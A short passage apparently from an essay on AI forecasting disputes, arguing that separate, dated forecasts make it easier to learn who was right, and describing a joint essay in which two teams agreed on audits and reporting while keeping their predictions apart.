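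A forced consensus also makes it harder to learn from events. If the two teams had published one compromise forecast, nobody could tell which team's view the news from 2026 supported. Because they published separate forecasts with names and dates, readers can check who changed position and whether they admitted it.

But visible disagreement gives opponents of regulation an excuse to delay it. A reader of the joint essay thanked its authors for answering people who say that, because experts disagree, "all caution should be thrown to the wind". Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarized arguments into concrete strategies in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, which also requires some eventual agreement.

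The joint essay avoids much of this conflict by separating what to do now from what to expect later. The two teams agreed on audits and reporting, stated where their forecasts diverged, and said they were working together on measurements to show whose forecast was coming true. If they publish those measurements before the results come in, both teams will find it harder to claim afterwards that they expected whatever happened.
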